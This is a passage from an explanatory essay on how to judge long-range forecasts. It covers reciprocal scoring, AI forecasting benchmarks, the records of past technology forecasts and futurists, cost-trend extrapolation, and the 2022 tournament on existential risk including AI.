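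*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward forecasters without waiting for the outcome. The organiser recruits people with good track records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and those who come closest win a prize. The organiser can pay them immediately, even if the question is how many people pandemics will kill in the next century.

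This should produce honest forecasts if the best way to guess what careful people will say is to work out the answer carefully. In the model by Karger and colleagues, each forecaster's research gives them the true answer plus a random error, which shrinks with more effort. Because the errors are random, a forecaster's own estimate is also their best guess at everyone else's average, so they can't do better than to report it. A larger prize gives them a reason to work harder.

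However, forecasters can also do well by all giving the same lazy answer. Suppose three people can answer 0 after no work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if they all give the same answer, whichever it is. Karger and colleagues show that the careful answer is the only rational choice if the others know that one of them always works hard, and if everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number.

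Karger and colleagues discuss other ways the method could fail. Friends in opposite groups might coordinate their answers, which organisers can discourage by keeping the groups anonymous. Forecasters might also leave out information that only they have, because the other group won't have used it. Large groups reduce this problem. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

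A bias that everyone shares is harder to deal with. If every forecaster's research led to an estimate five percentage points too high, they would all still score well by reporting the inflated number. Karger and colleagues rely on good track records to make such biases unlikely, so their method partly assumes that skill on short-range questions carries over to the long-range ones it is meant to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor add that more effort may not bring forecasters closer to the truth about AI, because there is so little evidence to find. They also point out that once a tournament publishes its median forecasts, participants in the next one can stay close to them.

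Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions that resolved within a month, on subjects such as the weather, oil prices and Covid cases. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. The first competed for a prize for accuracy, the second competed for a prize for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a random draw. Their median errors, on a standardised scale where lower is better, were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. Trying to match the panel therefore worked about as well as trying to be accurate, though it did slightly worse on a second measure that also accounted for people's uncertainty.

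This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder, but weak evidence about forecasts for 2100, because these participants could look up useful information and imitate a panel of proven forecasters. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 methods of rewarding answers that nobody can check. Lehmann calls the results for reciprocal scoring very promising, but considers the overall evidence for such methods too weak to recommend them yet. One study in the review found that a related method, which scores people against the crowd's forecast, produced more accurate judgements about unlikely events than simply asking, and worked about as well as the Brier score.

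Scoring forecasters against other people can also identify the skilled ones sooner. According to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 ordinary questions to tell skill from luck, and participants in Tetlock's original project needed nine months to build that record. Comparing forecasters' answers with the crowd's would give a provisional ranking on the first day, but someone who correctly disagreed with the crowd could rank near the bottom.

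Organisers can also check whether a person's forecasts are consistent with one another. Dickens cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5%. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%, although this is only one way for the first outcome to happen. Such a check can reveal careless forecasts, but consistent forecasts may still be inaccurate.

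### Early signs agreed in advance

People who disagree about a distant event can look for nearer events that would change their minds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people who disagreed about AI, and published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. At the start, the median member of the worried group put the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 at 25%, while the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. Over eight weeks they read, argued and searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates as much as possible.

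A useful question has an uncertain answer that would change a forecaster's estimate. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and thinks some warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. If it appears, they will raise their estimate to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, they will lower it to 0.41%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, must still be 1%. By the institute's measure, a question like this is between 5% and 10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half of each group found a question that informative.

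It was much harder to find a question that would bring the two sides together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. After the eight weeks of discussion, the worried group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

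Closing 5% of the gap is a fair result for one question. The institute points out that if one question could settle a dispute, the two sides would probably already disagree less. Several questions could together close more of the gap, and fourteen would halve it if each closed 5% of what remained. But the answers may be related, and the institute doesn't know how closely, so the combined effect could be smaller.

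Superforecasters and subject experts did equally well on near-term questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, so near-term accuracy hasn't yet shown which side to trust about 2100. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes a plan to use questions resolving by 2030 to look for a link between medium-term accuracy and long-term beliefs. Most of the questions will resolve in 2030, when one side may turn out to have forecast the intervening years better. The institute leaves open how far we should then trust that side about 2100.

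### What AI forecasters change

AI systems can build track records much faster than people can. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a Metaculus contest for AI forecasters that released a question every two hours, day and night, and closed each one after an hour and a half. A system that can answer thousands of questions could also take tests of rare events long enough to exhaust a human panel.

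The best-known comparison of AI systems with superforecasters is *ForecastBench* (2024). Its main safeguard is to ask only questions that nobody can answer yet, so that no system can have seen the outcome in its training data. Each round has 500 questions, half from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. Superforecasters were ahead when it began.

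In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported that the leading AI system, from the company Cassi AI, had probably matched the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events. The institute warned that the results fit equal accuracy better than an AI lead.

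Good Judgment's chief executive, Hatch, also points out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the newer systems and the superforecasters haven't answered any of the same questions. The same weakness made Narayanan and Kapoor's imaginary contest so inefficient. ForecastBench tries to correct for it by estimating each question's difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports other concerns from superforecasters. Many questions are about finance, sport and the weather, where quick access to data helps, and with new systems entering every two weeks, one may eventually win by luck.

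Another objection is that the systems may be copying market prices. Those in the main contest can see the market's price for a question, and Good Judgment notes that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 entries with a forecaster who only repeated the market price, and 442 did clearly worse. None did clearly better after Dominus adjusted for the number of comparisons, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved, fewer than the hundred or so it usually takes to tell skill from luck.

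Even the published scores are hard to compare over time. Since March 2026, ForecastBench has used an index based on the Brier score, on which a perfect forecaster gets 100. Under the unadjusted formula in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, someone who always says 50% gets 50. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters' score on market questions at 80.3 in April. By August it was 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus found that the pool of questions had become harder and the benchmark had rescaled everyone's score.

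Other evidence makes near-equality more believable. Professionals and AI systems did answer the same questions in the summer 2026 Metaculus contest, and the result was a near-tie, though Wilson adds that four of the ten professionals each beat every AI system. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI agents are now close to human performance. A year earlier, he thought they couldn't compete with the best people.

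ForecastBench may already contain a modest test of tail risks. Dominus reports that some AI systems have been tested on about 3,000 resolved market questions, and that the market gave about half of all such questions a chance below 5% or above 95%. On the same assumptions as before, about 200 questions on events with a chance below 5% would be enough to detect a forecaster who never gives a probability below 5%. But a system could pass this test by repeating the market's prices, without any judgement of its own.

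A machine's speed doesn't help measure its skill at forecasting distant events, because its fifteen-year forecast, like a person's, can't be scored until 2041. The first ForecastBench questions to resolve were mostly short-range, and such questions may even reward habits that make long-range forecasts worse. Sempere suggests that "things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for the next few months but perhaps bad advice for the next few decades.

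Researchers could avoid the wait by testing AI systems on past events. A system trained only on texts written before 1990 could make thousands of forecasts about 2005 in a day, and we could score them immediately. *AI Forecasting in 2026* notes that several papers claiming that AI beats superforecasters relied on questions that had already resolved. On such questions, a system may have picked up the answers from its training data or a web search, and a single later document could reveal the outcome of a major invention. For now, most of the evidence on long-range forecasting comes from predictions people made decades ago, many of them too vague to score.

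## How past long-range technology forecasts turned out

People who argue about long-range forecasting tend to cite a few old predictions that suit their side, either ones that now look prescient or ones that failed badly. Muehlhauser looked for more systematic evidence on behalf of Open Philanthropy, whose grants may take decades to produce results. In 2019 he concluded that we can learn little from old forecasts, and gave seven reasons.

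### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

Many old forecasts are too vague to grade, such as one from 1964 about "high-IQ machines". Others are precise but hard to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but researchers who tried to check it had to guess because neither of the sources they found had figures for exactly that year.

Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, and readers can badly misjudge what their words meant. In 1961 American military planners gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a "fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote this later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

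Past forecasts also usually lack a baseline that would show how hard they were to get right. Anyone can predict that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years, but for less obvious forecasts, hardly anyone recorded what a simple trend or a poll of educated people would have predicted at the time. Most forecasters had little reason to try hard, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, the organisers of even the best-known exercises never checked their results.

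If one forecasting method did better than another, we usually can't tell why. For example, forecasters who extended trends may have succeeded because they mostly wrote about computers. Researchers could separate the effect of the method from that of the subject by assigning methods at random, but they can't do that with forecasts that have already been made.

Muehlhauser's last reason is that old forecasts may differ too much from the ones we need now. For example, Philip Tetlock asked experts to predict which party would control a legislature two elections ahead, a question close to guesswork. Open Philanthropy sometimes relies on forecasts of stable trends, which are easier to make, and sometimes on forecasts of events that have never happened, which may be harder.

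These problems make it equally hard to defend long-range forecasts by pointing to their past success or to dismiss a new one by claiming that such forecasts always fail.

### Political forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* mainly compared forecasts one or two years ahead with forecasts three to five years ahead, because few longer ones had resolved, yet it is often cited as proof that nobody can forecast more than five years ahead. Accuracy declined towards chance over those five years, though Muehlhauser found that it fell less than he had expected from people's descriptions of the result. Tetlock later wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and occasional lucky hits.

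*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of forecasts collected in 1988 and 1997. In 1988, Tetlock asked 13 people how likely each of 21 countries and groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he asked 34 people similar questions and added 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions break away. Some participants were specialists in the subject, and the rest were well-educated generalists. By 2022, all the 25-year forecasts could be scored.

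The table compares their average Brier scores, where lower is better, with two baselines. One always predicts no change. The other uses the average rate at which such changes happened as its forecast for every country, though nobody could have known that rate in advance.

| Subject | Years ahead | Specialists | Generalists | Average rate | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
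| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Even at 25 years, the nuclear specialists' average error was half that of the better baseline. They gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't. One wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

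Border specialists did no better than generalists. Both groups' error was about a third lower than the baseline's at ten years but only about an eighth lower at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than they understand why borders change.

This is good evidence against the claim that skill always disappears after five years, but the study is very small. The specialists' success depends on three cases, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

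An unlikely event, nuclear war, could have reversed the ranking. The nuclear specialists gave it a 5% chance within ten years, while the others gave it 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out in that time, their average score on the 10-year and 25-year questions would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for everyone else.

### Technology forecasts for the year 2000

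The best-known list of long-range technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Kahn was a prominent nuclear strategist who had turned to studying the future. He and Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century.

Albright had eight experts grade Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one they found baffling. A forecast passed if its average grade was 2 or better, and about 45 passed. The highest-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business and satellite broadcasts to homes. The lowest-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications passed, so the pass rate for the other eight fields together was well below 45%.

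Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2017) considers whether they meant something weaker, but points to a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they seem to have given chances of between 17% and 83%. The first 100 must therefore have seemed more likely than that. If they gave each of the 100 a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score would be

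0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45,

far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Yet the list may still have been useful. A reader who knew that about half of such forecasts come true could have ignored the stated confidence and prepared for several of the innovations.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Predicted events were as likely to arrive early as late, so adding a few years to every date would not have made the forecasts more accurate. They also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data.

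Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, had described the same project in a 2012 report for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the report found that methods based on numerical trends predicted timing better than methods based on opinion. Open Philanthropy then paid for a follow-up on long-range forecasts, which Mullins completed in 2018. Muehlhauser found it hard to learn much from the results, partly because the "random" forecasts Mullins used as a baseline did not convince him.

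Also in 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed forecasts of military technology made 20 to 30 years ahead. They judged overall accuracy to be high, and found that forecasts about gathering and processing information were more accurate than those about physical effects. Albright and Fye's group had found a similar advantage for computing. A good record in computing is therefore weak support for a forecast about a field such as new materials.

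### The dispute over famous futurists

Holden Karnofsky, who believes AI could make this the most important century in history, often met the objection that people are bad at predicting the distant future. He tested this objection in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) against the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of science fiction. He chose them because they had thought about technology but were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions.

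The consultancy Arb Research collected about a third of the three writers' non-fiction and graded the predictions in it as right, wrong, or unclear, which included near misses. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already widely known) to 5 (no trend behind it). The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5. The column that counts unclear predictions as wrong is a new calculation from Arb's figures.

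| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Share right, leaving out unclear | Share right, counting unclear as wrong | Difficult predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

Asimov's predictions impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read books. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein did badly, and some of his correct predictions were easy, such as that nobody would travel through time. He was right that we would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, but elsewhere he predicted that we would find one.

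Another critic, who examined well-known futurists in the same year, was much harsher. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 4 of 59 predictions right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others were too vague to score. The software engineer Steve Yegge, who never claimed to be a futurist, got 50% right.

Part of the gap comes from who was chosen. The futurists became known for bold visions of the future, while Yegge wrote in 2004 about his own industry, mostly looking five to ten years ahead. The critic also found Yegge by trying to remember people who had been right, and admits that this could bias the comparison. Karnofsky's choice avoids the most obvious bias, but one of his readers suspects that some remains, because science fiction writers whose imagined futures soon looked ridiculous may have been less likely to stay famous.

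The rules for grading matter at least as much. Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis publicised an accuracy of 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were only a year or two off. The critic graded the list Diamandis cited by whether each prediction was true as written, and got 7%. For example, Kurzweil had expected a voice-activated typewriter by 1985, but computers only became good at taking dictation decades later.

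Two groups of volunteers graded predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. They rated about as many of his predictions for 2009 true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For 2019, false and weakly false grades outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one, and 52% of all grades were plain "false". Karnofsky called this record somewhere between mediocre and fine.

The critic objected that volunteers could skip predictions, so those graded by more people counted for more. If we average the grades for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 predictions for 2019 (about 3%) count as clearly true, compared with 12% of the individual grades. But averaging also reduces the clearly false share, from 52% to about 30%, because disagreement between graders pulls the average towards the middle. The lower figure for true predictions therefore doesn't show that Kurzweil's record was four times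 worse than Karnofsky thought.

Even a one-sentence forecast can be hard to grade. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that we would have space travel much sooner than fifty years from then. Arb graded this as wrong, but a reader objected that the first satellite went up eight years later. Arb's researcher replied that the passage describes an elderly aunt who has retired to the Moon, so Heinlein meant travel for ordinary people. Arb had also given Heinlein credit for his prediction that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. The same reader complained that this prediction was wrong, and Arb changed the grade to "ambiguous".

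Automated grading produced similar disagreements. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model extract and grade the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov. The model and Arb agreed on the grades for seven of the ten predictions they had both found, even though Spicer had adjusted the model's instructions to bring its grades closer to Arb's. Ten predictions are too few to measure the rate of agreement reliably, but a difference of ten percentage points between two futurists' scores could easily come from the graders.

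Strict grading prevents futurists from claiming success whenever something vaguely similar happens, but it can also hide useful information. A prediction that comes true ten years late is wrong as written, but it may still have helped someone plan a forty-year career. Kurzweil's defenders make this argument about his predictions, and add that we should forgive more errors in someone who makes bold ones. The critic replies that Kurzweil's correct predictions were mostly dull, such as continued economic growth and the wide use of cochlear implants, which help deaf people hear. If so, the success rate of his bold predictions was below 7%.

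The best record the critic found was that of the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all 23 of his resolved bets. Difficulty also explains this record, because he mostly bet against people who expected something dramatic. We should take Caplan's judgement seriously when he bets against a wild claim, but someone who uses this strategy will hardly ever give a useful warning.

Karnofsky's rating of "fine" is reasonable for Asimov and Clarke but generous for Heinlein and Kurzweil. He argues only that forecasts of this quality deserve attention, so the record doesn't need to be excellent. He also expects today's AI forecasts to do better because people have put far more work into them. The critic doubts that extra work helps when the result depends on a guessed number.

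### Judging forecasters by their methods

Few people who forecast decades ahead have a track record at that range, so the critic wanted to know which methods had worked in the past. We could then judge new forecasters by their methods.

The least accurate futurists often applied one big idea to everything, usually that progress would keep accelerating. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would grow by more than a year annually. At that rate, people's remaining life expectancy would never run out. The actual increase was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide increase came from poorer countries catching up. A graph of life expectancy since 1950 would have shown roughly steady or slowing growth.

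Other futurists identified a trend correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Dixon correctly expected phone lines to become cheaper, and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. People bought mobile phones instead, which he had also predicted would spread.

The more accurate forecasters knew their subject in detail and examined their own mistakes. In internal memos about the internet from the 1990s, Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives foresaw that the web browser could become a platform for other software, as Windows was, and described how this might weaken their company. The software engineer Steve Yegge graded his own predictions more harshly than a critic did.

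This agrees with the success of Tetlock's nuclear specialists, but the evidence is weak. Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's CEO, also knew the industry well, but said in 2007 that the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market. The border specialists knew their subject too, and did no better than generalists. To find out how much detailed knowledge helps, we would need to collect forecasts from many insiders before knowing who was right.

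### Extending cost trends

Researchers can test a numerical method on the past more fairly than human judgment, which can be influenced by knowing what happened. They give the method only the data available in, say, 1990, and compare its forecasts with what happened later.

The best-tested methods forecast costs. An experience curve assumes that the cost of a product falls by the same percentage each time the total number ever made doubles:

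cost = a × (total production)^(−b),

where a sets the starting level and b sets how fast the cost falls. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, b is about 0.32, and ten doublings bring the cost down to 0.8¹⁰, or 11% of its original level.

A simpler method than the experience curve assumes that costs fall by a steady percentage each year. The two methods give the same forecast when total production grows at a steady rate. For example, if production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 7% a year. But if a government suddenly buys large quantities, the experience curve predicts that costs will fall faster, while the forecast from the yearly trend stays the same.

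In 2016 researchers tested the yearly method on cost records for 53 technologies. They also worked out how large its errors should be. Suppose costs depart from the trend by a typical random amount s each year, and we have n years of past data. The typical error h years ahead, measured on a logarithmic scale, is then

s × √(h + h²/n).

The first term, h, comes from good and bad years that add up over time. The second comes from estimating the trend with limited data, since a small mistake in the yearly rate repeats itself every year. With 20 years of data, a cost that falls by 10% a year and a typical yearly departure of 10%, the forecasts are:

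| Years ahead | Forecast cost, as a share of today's | Range with about a two-in-three chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 46% to 76% |
| 10 | 35% | 24% to 51% |
| 20 | 12% | 6% to 23% |

At 20 years, the top of the range is more than three times the bottom, but the forecast still rules out many outcomes. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, which makes the errors larger than this simple formula implies. Once the researchers allowed for that, the spread of the actual errors matched their prediction well. They therefore had a realistic estimate of how wrong their forecasts could be, which Kahn and Wiener lacked.

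The method does not predict that every technology will get cheaper. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has shown no lasting trend over 150 years, and electricity from nuclear power has generally become more expensive. Solar panels have fallen in price by about 10% a year since 1980. Someone who assumed in the 1950s that nuclear power would get cheaper the way solar panels later did would have been badly wrong, so the method is of little use until a technology has some cost history of its own.

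Experts often did worse by ignoring past trends where these existed. Energy modellers made nearly 3,000 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year, or 23% over the decade, and every projection was below 6% a year. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade. Extending the earlier trend of 10% a year would have given a fall of 65%. A later comparison for several energy technologies also found that cost models were generally closer than experts to actual 2019 costs, though both usually underestimated progress.

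These results are a good reason to trust a cost trend more than an expert who predicts that it will suddenly slow down. But a cost trend doesn't predict what people will do with the cheaper product, as Dixon's phone lines show. Arb's figures suggest that this is harder to predict. Excluding unclear cases, the three science fiction writers were right about 51% of the time on what technology would be able to do, but only 35% of the time on how it would affect the economy or culture.

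The engineer's forecast of an upheaval within fifteen years depends on both the cost forecast and the claim about its effects. If the cost forecast has an 80% chance of being close enough, and we give the claim about its effects the writers' 35%, the whole forecast has a 28% chance of being right. That is well above the 1% needed to justify the precaution in the earlier example, but below the 49% needed to justify the ban. The engineer's true chance is probably lower, since an upheaval is a bolder claim than most of those in Arb's collection.

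## Who foresaw the progress of AI

Forecasts about AI lack some of the problems that make older predictions hard to grade. Since 2021, hundreds of people have given numerical forecasts on precise questions about AI, and we now know many of the answers. Some had excellent forecasting records, some knew the field, and a few relied on a detailed argument of their own, so we can compare their accuracy.

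### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and finally revised them again in teams that mixed superforecasters and experts. They could win money for accurate forecasts and for persuasive explanations.

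By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Several were about AI, including four on how well it would do in tests and competitions. Three of these asked how well it would score on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding long texts (QuALITY). The fourth asked when it would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual results:

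| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result about two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. All four answers depended on how quickly language models improved after 2022, so they are closer to one test than to four. A single factor of two to four would give someone who had trusted both groups equally on AI 67% to 80% confidence in the experts. Multiplying the four factors would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1, but that would be justified only if the questions were independent.

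Another of the superforecasters' predictions failed within a year. Their median estimate for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. In 2023 Scott Alexander pointed out in *The Extinction Tournament* that training GPT-4 had already cost $63 million, according to a leak.

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting it to advance faster than it did. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate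 on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general habit of expecting technology to advance quickly.

Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues". These rules were accurate partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat "no change" but not the trend.

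The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had organised a smaller contest to forecast AI test scores between 2021 and 2023, with similar results. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. The best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt himself and from the crowd on Metaculus.

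### Forecasts of extinction

The tournament's organisers also wanted to know whether people who forecast the near future well hold particular views about the distant future. They defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These were the median probabilities for the period up to 2100:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
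|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The last row gives the AI experts' view. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. Tail risks are so hard to score that we can't tell directly from the 38 answers whether 0.38% or 3% is closer to the truth, and the near-zero correlations rule out the most obvious indirect method, which is to trust the more accurate forecasters.

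The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants who best predicted one another's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This supports the sceptics only if people who are better at predicting others' opinions are also better at predicting catastrophes.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that so few participants changed their minds because people look harder for evidence that supports their view when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

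Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, found that many other superforecasters dismissed recent progress as the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. He thought people were underestimating AI, but couldn't find a way to persuade them. The superforecasters' reference class was reasonable, since people had exaggerated the prospects of AI for decades, but it misled them in 2022. Distrust of exciting arguments prevents many mistakes, but here it probably made skilled forecasters less accurate.

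But underestimating the pace of progress doesn't explain most of the disagreement about extinction. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI rose only from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the AI experts' figure, which didn't assume AGI. The two sides mostly disagreed about what would happen after AGI arrived, which can't be settled by test scores.

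We should also be careful about the word "experts". McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among those he met. About 42% of the experts had attended an event of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

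The wording of a question can also greatly change people's answers about small risks. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. Practised forecasters are probably less sensitive to wording, but the organisers hadn't tested this.

### Whom an official should have believed

An official who consulted superforecasters about AI in 2022 because they had the best forecasting records would have expected much slower progress than occurred. Defenders of relying on track records can reply that superforecasters had earned theirs mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics, so nobody had shown that their skill would carry over to AI. They can add that extending the current trend, a method with a good record, beat the individual participants in both groups. This reply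 is fair, but it means that an official has to consider the subject when choosing a forecaster.

Estimates of risk can also depend on which track record one trusts. The Metaculus crowd, which did well in Steinhardt's contest, put the chance of a similar global catastrophe at 30% in the summer of 2022, compared with the superforecasters' 9%. Alexander suspects that the site attracts people who are already worried about such risks. Someone who follows the proportional rule would still have to decide whether a record on AI test scores matters more than one on world politics.

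Some people have relied on the tournament's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether faster scientific progress is worth its dangers, treats them as the "gold standard" for the risk of a biological catastrophe, while accepting that they may be wrong. Alexander had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33% and found it hard to justify ignoring so many careful people, but he thought the sceptics' arguments, as McCluskey described them, were poor. He settled on 20% to 25%, which gives roughly a third of the weight to the AI experts' 3% and the rest to his own view.

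For people who would decide by the stakes, the most useful results came from surveys before and after the tournament. Organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 extra researchers, among risks to humanity. Both groups gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight. This is good evidence that people can agree on a small, useful step without agreeing on a probability. They agreed less about larger sums. When asked how to spend $50 billion in a world doing nothing about any of the risks, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first in the later survey.

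### A forecast built on computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a report on when to expect transformative AI. The report, usually called Bio Anchors, used biology to estimate how much computing power it would take to train such a system. One estimate was based on the computation a human brain performs, and another on all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. Cotra averaged several such estimates, giving more weight to the more plausible ones, then projected when AI developers would be able to afford that much computing power. The central forecast was around 2050.

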